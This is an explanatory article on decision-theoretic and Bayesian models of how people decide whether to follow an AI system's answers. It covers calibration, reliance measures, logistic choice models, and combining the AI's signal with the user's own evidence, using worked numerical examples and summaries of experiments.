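# Modelling how people trust AI systems: decision theory, signals and confidence

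## Trust, signals and confidence: the ideas the models share

A formal model of trust in AI describes mathematically how a person decides whether to follow an AI system's answer. The person sees the answer, sometimes with a confidence score. They usually have some evidence of their own, and they may remember how earlier answers turned out. The model uses this information to calculate a probability that the AI is right, then converts that probability into a choice between the AI's answer and the person's own. Researchers fit such models to people's choices in experiments, or use them to work out what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. Most of the methods come from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. The word trust, and much of the confusion around it, comes from sociology and from human factors, the branch of engineering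 that studies people working with machines.

### Why researchers want a formula

Most experimenters define "appropriate reliance" as accepting the AI's answer when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that this definition can lead to contradictory conclusions about the same people. In many experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by following the AI more, which looks like under-reliance. Yet experimenters find that most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong answers, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues attribute the confusion to using one term for two different problems. A person may have a mistaken belief about how often the AI is right, or may have the correct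 belief and then choose badly. Publishing the AI's accuracy might help with the first problem but not the second.

Experiments also need a clearly defined decision problem. To call a choice a mistake, the experimenter needs to know what the person knew and what they stood to gain or lose, and the person needs to have known it too. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, looked at 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information for a rational person to find the best choice.

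This precision requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to each case or an agreed standard that stands in for one. The models therefore work well for diagnoses and factual questions but hardly apply to music recommendations.

### Belief, attitude and act

The sociologist Diego Gambetta gave the best-known probabilistic definition of trust in 1988. On his account, trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will do us some good, or at least no harm, for us to consider cooperating with them. This definition combines a probability with a threshold, and formal models separate the two. They define trust as the probability, meaning the user's belief about how likely the AI is to be right, on one case or in general. The threshold depends on the stakes and is part of the decision. Experimenters who take this view often ask users to estimate the probability directly. *Human-in-the-Loop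 User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), for instance, treats users' estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of their trust.

Human factors researchers, by contrast, mostly treat trust as an attitude. The field had taken up trust in machines by the 1980s, with Bonnie Muir's work among the earliest. In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gave the definition that later papers tend to quote: trust is the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They had in mind accidents like that of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, meanwhile, rejected automated controllers that could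 have helped them. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow.

Researchers measure the attitude with questionnaires. In the one from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rate on a five-point scale how far they agree that an AI fact-checker is competent, that it is honest, that its developers had good intentions, and that they themselves would feel comfortable acting on its information. An average over such items is not a probability. The paper lists the items under the heading "Subjective reliance", which suggests how confused the terms have become.

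Reliance proper is the act of following the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues measure it only on the cases where user and AI disagree, since a user who would have said yes anyway reveals nothing by agreeing with an AI that says yes:

$$\text{reliance level}=P(\text{user's final answer}=\text{AI's answer}\mid\text{AI's answer}\neq\text{user's own answer})$$

If the user and the AI disagree on 30 cases out of 100 and the user switches to the AI's answer on 18 of them, the reliance level is 60%.

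How much people rely on an AI can differ from both what they believe about it and their attitude towards it. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI "terrible at math" but still used it, because at two in the morning there was nobody else to ask. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. A decision model can easily account for this, because the students' belief in the AI was low but so was the value of the alternative. Questionnaire scores account for reliance less well. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, trust in the system's competence was the only dimension of questionnaire trust that predicted reliance, and it did so weakly (p = 0.04). In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that trust measures are a poor guide to whether people rely on AI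 appropriately.

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, the user's belief about how likely their own answer is to be right. A user who thinks the AI's answer has an 80% chance of being right can sensibly ignore it if they have good reason to give their own answer a 95% chance.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote Gambetta and disagree with him. If trust were only a probability, they argue, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right to call the word redundant. Their example is an anxious father who asks his son about the character, education and morals of the young man accompanying his daughter, rather than for the probability of an assault. Whatever probability the father arrives at rests on the answers. The same applies to trust in machines. Suppose one user thinks an AI errs at random on a fifth of all images, and another thinks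 it errs on the fifth that are blurred. Both expect it to be right on 80% of images, but only the second user knows when to check its answer.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, that computational models reduce trust to reliability. Such models overlook a user's unease when an AI reaches its goal in a way the user cannot explain, or pursues goals the user does not share. They still propose a numerical measure, because an AI built to work with people has to estimate how much those people trust it. Their measure rises with the probability the user assigns to the AI meeting some standard the user has set. The disagreement is therefore partly about which event the probability should describe. For a task with one correct answer, "the AI is right" is a reasonable choice of event, and the objection applies mainly to where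 the user's probability comes from.

Researchers do not observe the belief directly either. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people reported, on a scale of 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future, and did so again after every result they saw. About two thirds of the time, the report did not change. Some of those people may have learned nothing and others may have shifted their belief by a point or two without reporting it, but the data cannot distinguish between them.

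### From prior to posterior

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the parts of a decision problem with a traveller who has an AI's prediction to help decide whether to book a flight. Invented numbers make the parts easier to understand.

The *state* is the fact, not yet known to the traveller, that determines how the choice will turn out. Here it is whether the flight will run late. The *prior* is the traveller's probability for each state before seeing any evidence about this flight. If one flight in four runs late, the prior for "late" is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A *signal* is anything the traveller observes whose probability depends on the state, such as a warning from the AI. A warning that came up equally often for late and punctual flights would carry no information.

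Suppose the AI flags 60% of the flights that will run late and 20% of those that will leave on time. Statisticians call each of these percentages a likelihood. It expresses how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* explains, and newcomers easily mistake it for the probability of the hypothesis itself. The *likelihood ratio* is one divided by the other: 60/20 = 3, so a warning is three times as probable if the flight is going to be late. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, combines the ratio with the prior:

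$$\frac{P(\text{late}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{on time}\mid\text{warning})}=\frac{P(\text{late})}{P(\text{on time})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{late})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{on time})}$$

The left-hand side is the *posterior* odds, the traveller's belief after the signal. Here it is 1/3 × 3 = 1, or even odds, so the warning raises the probability of a delay from 25% to 50%. Silence from the AI is also a signal, with a likelihood ratio of 40/80, which lowers the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%.

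Many models work with *log odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale 50% sits at 0, 80% at about +1.39 and 20% at about −1.39 (with natural logarithms). Multiplying odds becomes adding log odds, so the traveller starts at −1.10, adds 1.10 for the warning and arrives at 0. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, recommends this scale because it makes the strength of evidence easier to grasp. A given signal moves the total by the same amount whatever the starting point. Several signals can be added together if they are independent once the state is fixed. This condition will matter a great deal when the signals are an AI's answer and a person's own reading of the same case.

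The *payoff* is the value of each choice in each state. Booking a flight that runs late might make one traveller miss a wedding and another spend an hour in a café. Both can have a posterior of 50% that the flight will be late and still be right to choose differently.

### Calibration and discrimination

A probability can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the answers are right. If an AI is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of an AI that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The AI is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers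 to check. Conversely, an AI that put 55% on every wrong answer and 60% on every right one would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. For factual questions, Yona and colleagues found values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in the published literature, some of it on models as old as GPT-4. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also mean withholding 52% of its correct answers.

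Both ideas also apply to the user. Lee and See described the calibration of trust, which is how well it matches what the machine can do, and its resolution, which is how finely it tracks differences in the machine's capability. Someone who trusts an 80%-accurate AI at exactly 80% on every case is well calibrated but can't tell when to overrule it.

### Two places for the correct answer

Ground truth enters the models at two different points, which are easy to confuse. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), it enters as outcome feedback. In each of 50 trials, participants watched a cloud of coloured dots, saw which colour the AI said was more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was correct. They then learned immediately whether their judgment was right. The experimenters had made the numbers of dots equal, so participants could learn only about the AI and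 got no useful evidence from the dots themselves.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, instead treat the correct answer as the unknown. For example, a physician wants to know whether a patient has a disease. The physician's training, tests and bedside impressions together form one signal, and the AI's output is another. The model doesn't require the physician to receive any feedback. The physician has to work out what the two signals together imply about this patient, which is harder if both rely on the same laboratory result.

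In the dot experiment, the user estimates a property of the AI from known answers, while the physician estimates an unknown answer with the AI's help. Real users often do both, since a physician who is unsure of a diagnosis may later learn the correct one and use it to judge the AI.

### A yes/no task at 70% and 80%

Most of the models can be tried on one small task. Each case has a correct answer, yes or no, and the two are equally common, so the prior odds are even. The user alone is right 70% of the time and the AI 80% of the time, and each is as accurate on the yes cases as on the no cases. In some cases the user leans towards one answer and the AI gives the other.

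These figures do not show how serious a mistake is, whether the user and the AI tend to go wrong on the same cases, or whether the user knows that the AI's figure is 80%. A user who does not know it has to learn it from results, from the AI's stated confidence or from something less direct. Each gap affects a different link in one chain. Signals lead to a belief, the belief leads to a choice, and the choice, when the correct answer comes to light, leads to feedback that changes the next belief. In the simplest model, the belief is given and the only question is what the user should do with it.

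## Deciding whether to follow the AI

Suppose the user leans towards no and the AI answers yes in the yes/no task, where the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the user multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the higher total. The user's trust in the AI determines the probabilities, and the payoffs determine how probable yes must be for the user to follow the AI.

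### When both mistakes cost the same

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, consider a user who earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Following the AI is then worth exactly the AI's probability of being right, and keeping one's own answer is worth the probability of being right oneself:

$$EU(\text{follow})=p_{AI}\times 1+(1-p_{AI})\times 0=p_{AI},\qquad EU(\text{keep})=p_{self}$$

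The user should follow the AI whenever the first number is larger. Since 80% is higher than 70%, a user who knows only these averages should follow the AI whenever they disagree.

Users who can tell when the AI is more likely to be right can do better than those who treat every case the same. If the AI's stated confidence rises with its chance of being right, there is a single switch-point, the confidence at which the AI is as likely to be right as the user. The user should take the AI's answer above the switch-point and keep their own below it. The surer users are of their own answers, the higher their switch-point. Users who are only guessing should always take the AI's answer.

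When two people disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so once the user has seen the AI's answer, the user's probability of being right and the AI's must add up to 100%. In this example they add up to 150%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the user can still decide by comparing the two probabilities, as long as the user and the AI make their mistakes independently, because the disagreement doesn't change which answer is more likely. If one kind of mistake is worse, the user needs a single probability that takes both answers into account. For now, we assume the user has one.

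### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

Let *p* be the user's probability, after seeing the AI's answer, that the correct answer is yes. Acting on yes is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, at the cost of a false positive, *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Acting on no is a mistake with probability *p*, at the cost of a false negative, *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Acting on yes has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,C_{FP}<p\,C_{FN}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{p}{1-p}>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

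If missing a disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the user should act as if the patient has the disease when the odds of it exceed 1 to 4, a probability above 20%. The threshold depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so making both ten times worse doesn't change it.

The same threshold looks different from the point of view of someone deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. If the AI answers yes, its chance of being right is *p*. If it answers no, its chance of being right is 1 − *p*. The user therefore has two acceptance thresholds, one for each answer:

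| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Accept a "yes" if the AI's chance of being right exceeds | Accept a "no" if it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 80% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 20% | 80% |

Suppose that misses cost four times as much, and that the user thinks the AI has a 75% chance of being right on each of two cases. The user should accept its yes on one and overrule its no on the other. An observer who saw only the second choice might well call it distrust. (The rule also assumes that the user has to choose on the spot. Paying to check the answer would be a third option.)

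### Trust minus self-confidence

Human factors researchers observed people making this kind of comparison before anyone had written down the rule for AI advice. John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could run the controls by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee found that a statistical model combining these ratings with each operator's individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators relied on the controllers. The biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

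The operators' trust and self-confidence were measured as ratings, not probabilities, so the difference between them is not a difference in expected utility. Still, as the equal-cost rule predicts, operators tended to leave the plant wholly on automatic when their trust exceeded their self-confidence and to run it wholly by hand when it didn't, with little in between.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the comparison into a model that unfolds over time. Trust and self-confidence each drift towards the operator's current estimate of how capable the automation and the manual control are. The operator's preference is the difference between them:

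$$\text{preference}=\text{trust}-\text{self-confidence}$$

An operator using automatic control switches to manual when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. Between those points, the operator stays in the current mode. Gao and Lee compared simulated operators with 24 real ones, and the simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance across four conditions. They had chosen some of the settings to fit the same data, so this wasn't a test on new people. In the condition with the best fit, setting the margin to zero reduced the variance explained from 79% to 6%, because the simulated operators kept switching back and forth within a trial and the real ones hardly ever did.

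Self-confidence also matters when people take advice one case at a time. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 trials on reasoning puzzles in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Participants switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at the bottom of a five-point scale and 35.9% of the time when it was at the top. The trials came from only 27 people, and the researchers ran the analysis after the fact. Still, people at the top of the scale switched surprisingly often. Either "5 out of 5" meant well short of certainty, or the AI's disagreement changed their minds, or they were not following a strict rule.

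### Adding noise

A strict rule predicts that a person facing the same case twice will choose the same way twice, and that someone whose belief is a hair above the threshold will accept every time. To allow for inconsistency, most models replace the sharp step with an S-shaped curve, the logistic function. If *b* is the user's belief that the AI is right and *t* is the acceptance threshold,

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(b-t)}}$$

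*k* measures how sensitive the user is to the gap between belief and threshold. With *k* = 10 and a threshold of 0.7, a user with a belief of 0.8 accepts 73% of the time and one with a belief of 0.6 accepts 27% of the time. As *k* grows, the curve approaches the strict rule, and at *k* = 0 the user accepts half the time, whatever their belief. Researchers often fit the same curve directly to behaviour. For example, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) predicts delegation from self-confidence on the previous trial.

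Gao and Lee fitted a curve to their simulated operators, with a midpoint of −0.09 and a steepness of 5.13. When trust and self-confidence are equal, the curve gives a 61% chance of automatic control, which reflects a bias towards automation that they built into the model.

The formula comes from expected utility. For the costs above, the difference in expected utility between acting on yes and acting on no is (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)(*p* − *t*). If noise of a fixed size disturbs the user's comparison of utilities, doubling both costs doubles *k* but doesn't change the threshold, so choices should become more consistent. The noise can come from a lapse of attention or a slip of the mouse. It can also come from evidence that the user saw and the researcher didn't, in which case it isn't a user error.

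The same method can model choices other than whether to accept an answer. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants choose between boxes. In one candidate model, the expected contents of a box depend on how well the participant thinks the AI can predict that choice. A logistic function then converts the difference in expected utility between the options into a probability of choosing each option.

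Other models distort the probabilities instead of adding noise. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, people typically treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A user who reads "90%" and acts as if it meant 80% may have the right threshold and still reject answers they should accept.

### Searching for the model that fits

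In *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, Wang, Lu and Yin (2022) systematically searched through the many ways to combine noise, distortion and self-confidence in a model. They split each decision into a utility component, in which the person works out the value of accepting and rejecting, and a selection component, which turns those values into a choice.

The researchers recruited 404 people online and asked each to judge whether 40 loan applicants would default. Participants saw an applicant's profile together with the AI's prediction and confidence, then accepted or rejected the prediction. The researchers had calibrated the confidence scores and told participants so. Participants earned 10 points for a correct decision and lost either 5 points (low-penalty group) or 20 points (high-penalty group) for a wrong one. They did not learn during the task whether their decisions were correct.

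For the utility component, Wang and colleagues tried plain expected utility and a version with distorted probabilities. They tried each on the AI's confidence alone and on four blends of it with the person's own judgement. For selection, they tried

- a constant rate of error,
- logistic choice,
- logistic choice with some chance of simply repeating the previous action.

They also tried each of these with an added bias towards accepting when the person agreed with the AI and towards rejecting when the person disagreed.

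Models that used only the AI's output did worse than an ordinary logistic regression. In a yes/no task, the AI's confidence in its own prediction is never below 50%, which is the rational threshold for accepting it with these payoffs. Someone who relied on that confidence alone would always accept the prediction, so under these models any rejection counts as an error.

The best models included the person's own judgement in both components. Their utility component moved the AI's probability and the person's probability towards 50%, then combined them as if they were independent. Their selection component added the push for agreement. In both groups, of all the combinations tried, this one gave the highest probability to the choices of people left out of the fitting. But it only matched the logistic regression, which didn't model psychology, so the reason to prefer it is that it is easier to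 interpret.

That interpretation needs care, because Wang and colleagues inferred these participants' own judgements instead of asking for them. They used a neural network trained on 211 other people who had assessed loans without an AI. The network estimated what an average person would think, not what each participant thought, and it agreed with the average person's yes or no on 78% of loans. The winning model also uses the person's judgement twice, which no rational user would do. Real participants may do this, but it is equally possible that the second use makes up for the inaccuracy of the first.

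In the loan task, the fitted chance of repeating the previous action was zero, whereas modelling Gao and Lee's operators required a strong tendency to repeat it. This is probably because taking over a running plant interrupts an ongoing process, while each loan is a separate decision.

### Weighing two confidences

In *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025) based their model more directly on the comparison between self and AI. In their Multi-Ball Motion task, five balls move towards the centre of a screen and the participant picks the one that will arrive first. Trials are harder when the arrival times are closer together. Twenty-one participants did 100 trials alone, then 100 with each of three AIs, which were right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time.

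The model assumes that people perceive the difficulty of a trial with some error. It uses Bayes' rule to turn the perceived difficulty into the probability that the participant will be right and the probability that the AI will be. The participant's own error rate comes from the solo trials, and the estimate of the AI changes with feedback. The model does not use the confidence ratings that participants gave during the experiment, so Ding and colleagues could check the model against them. Both the ratings and the model's estimates showed less confidence in the 60% AI than in the 90% AI, and no significant change in self-confidence.

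The payoffs were lopsided. Participants who trusted the AI won 30 points if it was right and lost 30 if it was wrong. Those who relied on themselves won or lost only 10. The expected values are therefore 30(2*p*<sub>AI</sub> − 1) and 10(2*p*<sub>self</sub> − 1), and a little algebra shows that a participant should trust the AI when

$$p_{AI}>\frac{1+p_{self}}{3}$$

In this experiment, the correct decision was often to choose the less accurate party. For example, a participant who was 90% sure of their own answer should have handed over to an AI with a 64% chance of being right.

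The model then uses a logistic curve, with its own intercept and slope for each participant, to convert the difference in expected utility, ΔEU, into a probability. It predicts "trust" if this probability exceeds the participant's personal threshold. Its predictions matched 97.6% of choices on average, and 92.3% for the participant it fitted worst. These figures are less impressive than they look because Ding and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise accuracy and describe no test on held-out trials. The payoffs also favoured trusting the AI, so a rule that always predicts trust would be a better baseline than random guessing.

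The personal thresholds are also misleading. Ding and colleagues read a high threshold as a sign of a cautious participant, but the intercept is a second measure of caution, and the prediction depends on the two together. Participant 17 had the highest threshold of all, 0.817, and also the highest intercept, 2.32. With this participant's slope of 0.177, the model predicts trust whenever

$$\Delta EU>\frac{\ln(0.817/0.183)-2.32}{0.177}\approx-4.7\text{ points}$$

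This "cautious" participant would trust the AI even at an expected loss of more than four points. Participant 3 had the lowest threshold, 0.515, but by the same calculation needed an expected gain of about 1.5 points to trust it.

### Changing the number on the screen

If people distort the probabilities they read, a designer could distort the display the other way. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried this, using a standard curve from prospect theory with a setting estimated from an international survey. On that curve, people treat a stated 80% as if it were 68%. The correction therefore exaggerates. Where the calibrated probability is 80%, the display shows 94%. (Their formula only approximates the inverse of the curve, which would give 91%.)

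In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and could revise their rating after seeing the AI's prediction. Different groups saw uncalibrated probabilities, calibrated ones, or corrected versions of either. Another group saw corrected probabilities unrelated to the outcomes.

Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's actions followed the predictions. Combining calibration with the correction raised the correlation between actions and predictions significantly above that of every other version, except in the loan task, where it was not significantly higher than with the correction alone. Trust ratings were similar across groups, except that the group with random outcomes gave lower ratings. People changed how they acted on the predictions without reporting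 any change in trust, which fits the idea that the correction acts between belief and choice.

People can follow the predictions more closely without making better decisions. In the loan task, a rating of 5 won or lost 10 cents and a rating of 4 won or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2, which favoured refusing the loan, won or lost 10 and 5 cents respectively. To maximise expected earnings, a participant should have chosen 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not and 1 whenever it was less likely. Ratings that rose smoothly with the probability would have earned less. The correction may also work simply by spreading the displayed numbers further apart, which makes differences between cases easier to distinguish from noise. A display that shows 94% for events that happen 80% of the time is also no longer calibrated, and attentive users may eventually notice.

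### Choosing between an AI and a person

Evidence-accumulation models also use the time people take to decide. In the best known, the drift diffusion model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the person makes the corresponding choice. The *drift rate* is the speed and direction of the build-up. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, since boundaries that are further apart make choices slower and more consistent. The starting point represents a bias towards one option before any evidence arrives.

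Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, fitted such a model to 102 Colombian students who read 30 hypothetical scenarios and chose between asking an AI and asking a person. The average drift rate was −1.26 (towards the AI) in factual scenarios and 0.70 (towards the person) in social ones. The starting point was close to neutral at 0.52, and the boundaries differed only modestly. On this account, the students began with no preference for either side, and the content of the question moved them towards one or the other.

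Students answered by moving a slider from 0 for the AI to 100 for the person. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas report that the correlation between drift rates and confidence averaged 0.74, and take this as support for the model. But the choices entered into the model and the measure of confidence both came from the slider's position, so a high correlation was to be expected. The AI was always on the left, and response times included the time spent moving the slider. There was no correct answer and nothing at stake, so a drift towards the AI might mean that students thought it more accurate, or only that they found it easier to ask.

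### Trust or caution?

All these models face a common difficulty, which the logistic formula makes plain. Only the difference between belief and threshold affects the probability of accepting. With *k* = 10, a user with a belief of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.7 accepts 73% of the time:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.8-0.7)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(0.7-0.6)}}=0.73$$

A user with a belief of 0.8 that the AI is right and a threshold of 0.7 for following it accepts its advice, and so does a user with a belief of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.6. Accept/reject choices of this kind can't distinguish a trusting but cautious user from a less trusting, less cautious one, however many choices are observed. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data gives a more precise estimate of the difference between belief and threshold, but doesn't reveal the value of either. Models that infer trust as a hidden state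 from behaviour, such as hidden Markov models, have the same problem unless something else fixes the threshold.

If the AI is in fact right 80% of the time, seeing its track record would help only the second user. The first might benefit more from discussing the actual consequences of a mistake.

Response times only partly help to separate belief, preference and caution. In a drift diffusion model with a neutral starting point, the probability of a choice depends on the drift rate multiplied by the distance between the boundaries, so estimating the two separately requires response times as well as choices. The distance between the boundaries represents caution, but only in the sense of reluctance to decide quickly. This is different from demanding more certainty before accepting an AI's answer than before rejecting it. The drift rate can also still mix belief with preference.

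One remedy is to ask users how likely the AI is to be right, then use their choices to estimate the threshold. However, their answers often change little in response to new information. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 78.6% of participants' beliefs stayed the same after an AI recommendation, and Biswas and colleagues found a similar pattern. People whose reports don't change may still have considered the AI's recommendation. One of the 2026 paper's models would leave about half of the beliefs unchanged even if people's prior views and the recommendations were random, and more if the two tended to agree, as they did in the study. Asking can also change the choice that follows, since a user who has just typed "80%" may feel obliged to act on it.

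Bets give people a reason to report honestly. An experimenter can offer a choice between a ticket that pays 10 points if the AI is right and one that pays 10 points with a known chance, then vary that chance until the user doesn't mind which ticket they get. If that happens at 80%, the user's belief is 0.8. Both tickets offer the same prize, so the user's attitude to risk should not affect the result, but a dislike of unknown odds would make trust look too low. A scoring rule instead pays according to how close the reported probability comes to the outcome. The common quadratic rule pays 1 − (*x* − *r*)², where *r* is the report and *x* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 otherwise. Someone with a belief of 0.8 expects 0.84 from an honest report and 0.83 from reporting 0.7. The difference is so small that users have little incentive to work out an exact figure. Both methods also need a correct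 answer to settle the payment.

A third approach is to vary the stakes and see when people switch from accepting the AI's answer to rejecting it. Suppose that rejecting the answer earns nothing, while accepting it wins *G* points if it is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. A rational user accepts if they think the AI's chance of being right is above *L*/(*G* + *L*). This threshold is 60% when the user can win 4 or lose 6, and 70% when they can win 3 or lose 7. A user who accepts half the time at the second pair of payoffs would appear to believe the AI has a 70% chance of being right.

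Varying the stakes can measure people's belief in the AI only if it moves the threshold for accepting the AI's advice. It didn't in the loan experiment of Wang and colleagues. Within each group, accepting and rejecting earned 10 points when correct and incurred the same penalty when wrong, so the threshold was 50% in both groups. The fitted belief in the AI was still lower in the high-penalty group for most combinations of AI and human confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that people believe the AI less when more is at stake. If so, varying the stakes changes the belief it is meant to measure. The result could also come from how the model was fitted. Two parts of the model, the distortion of probabilities and the sensitivity of choice, both control how steeply acceptance rises with the probability that the AI is right, and close to 50% only their product affects the slope. A flatter curve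 in the high-penalty group could therefore be fitted as weaker belief even if people only chose less consistently.

Users may also have worries that the experimenter's payoffs leave out, such as being embarrassed if a machine misleads them. If this worry raises a user's threshold by ten percentage points whatever the payoffs, a user with a belief of 0.8 will switch at the same payoffs as a user with a belief of 0.7 and no such worry, so the experimenter again can't tell them apart by their choices. Combining the methods helps. If a user reports 80% but switches at the payoffs that suit 70%, the gap could be due to caution or a careless report. A separate bet on whether the AI is right, with no decision about the case attached, can help the experimenter tell which.

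## Combining the AI's answer with one's own evidence: the theory

When the user leans towards no and the AI answers yes, the user needs a single probability that the correct answer is yes before weighing the consequences of a mistake. They can calculate it with Bayes' rule, but only if they know how accurate they and the AI each are and how often both make the same mistakes. Most of the theory concerns the frequency of these shared mistakes, which people rarely know.

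### Agreement and disagreement

In the yes/no task, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. A yes from the user therefore has a likelihood ratio of 70/30, and a yes from the AI has one of 80/20. Suppose that their mistakes are independent, so that learning that the AI got a case wrong says nothing about whether the user did too. The prior odds are even. If both say yes, the odds of yes are

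$$\frac{70}{30}\times\frac{80}{20}\approx 9.3,\quad\text{a probability of about }90\%$$

If the user says no and the AI says yes, the user's ratio turns upside down:

$$\frac{30}{70}\times\frac{80}{20}\approx 1.7,\quad\text{a probability of about }63\%$$

On the log odds scale, the user's answer has a weight of 0.85 and the AI's has a weight of 1.39. The two weights are added if the answers agree, and one is subtracted from the other if they disagree.

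If both kinds of error are equally bad, the user should therefore still side with the AI in every disagreement. The final answer is then always the AI's, so the user is right 80% of the time, as often as the AI alone. Comparing the two answers still helps the user decide which ones to check, because the AI is much more likely to be wrong in the 38% of cases where they disagree.

The user's evidence can change the decision if one kind of error is worse than the other. When the user's answer is yes and the AI's is no, the probability of yes is 37%. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for choosing yes is 20%, so the user should overrule the AI.

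A user can also benefit from being surer of some cases than others. Suppose the user's 70% accuracy comes from being right 90% of the time on half the cases and guessing on the other half. If they can tell which cases are which, they should keep their own answer on the first half and take the AI's on the second. They will then be right 85% of the time, more often than either the user or the AI alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*.

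### Why 90% is usually too high

If a physician and an AI read the same blurred X-ray and one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. The table shows the effect of these shared errors on 100 cases, with the user's accuracy held at 70% and the AI's at 80%.

| | Independent mistakes | Some shared mistakes | User wrong whenever the AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 62 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 12 | 20 |
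| Only the AI right | 24 | 18 | 10 |
| Only the user right | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 90% | 84% | 78% |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 63% | 69% | 100% |

In the last column, the user's agreement slightly lowers the probability that the AI is right, from 80% to 78%. A user who still reports 90% shows *correlation neglect*, which means treating the AI's signal and their own as independent when they share evidence. Experimenters have found this mistake in several settings, including among radiologists.

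A user who knows both their own accuracy and the AI's can detect shared mistakes without learning any correct answers. If their mistakes were independent, the user and the AI would agree on 62 cases in 100. If they agree on 74, they must both be wrong on 12.

### An earlier model: people and image classifiers

Bayesian methods for combining a person's predictions with a machine's are older than the current interest in chatbots. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, multiplied a classifier's probabilities by the likelihood of the label a person had chosen. They could estimate the method's parameters from as few as ten labelled examples, and the combination was consistently more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points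 out that the method assumes the person's predictions are independent of the classifier's.

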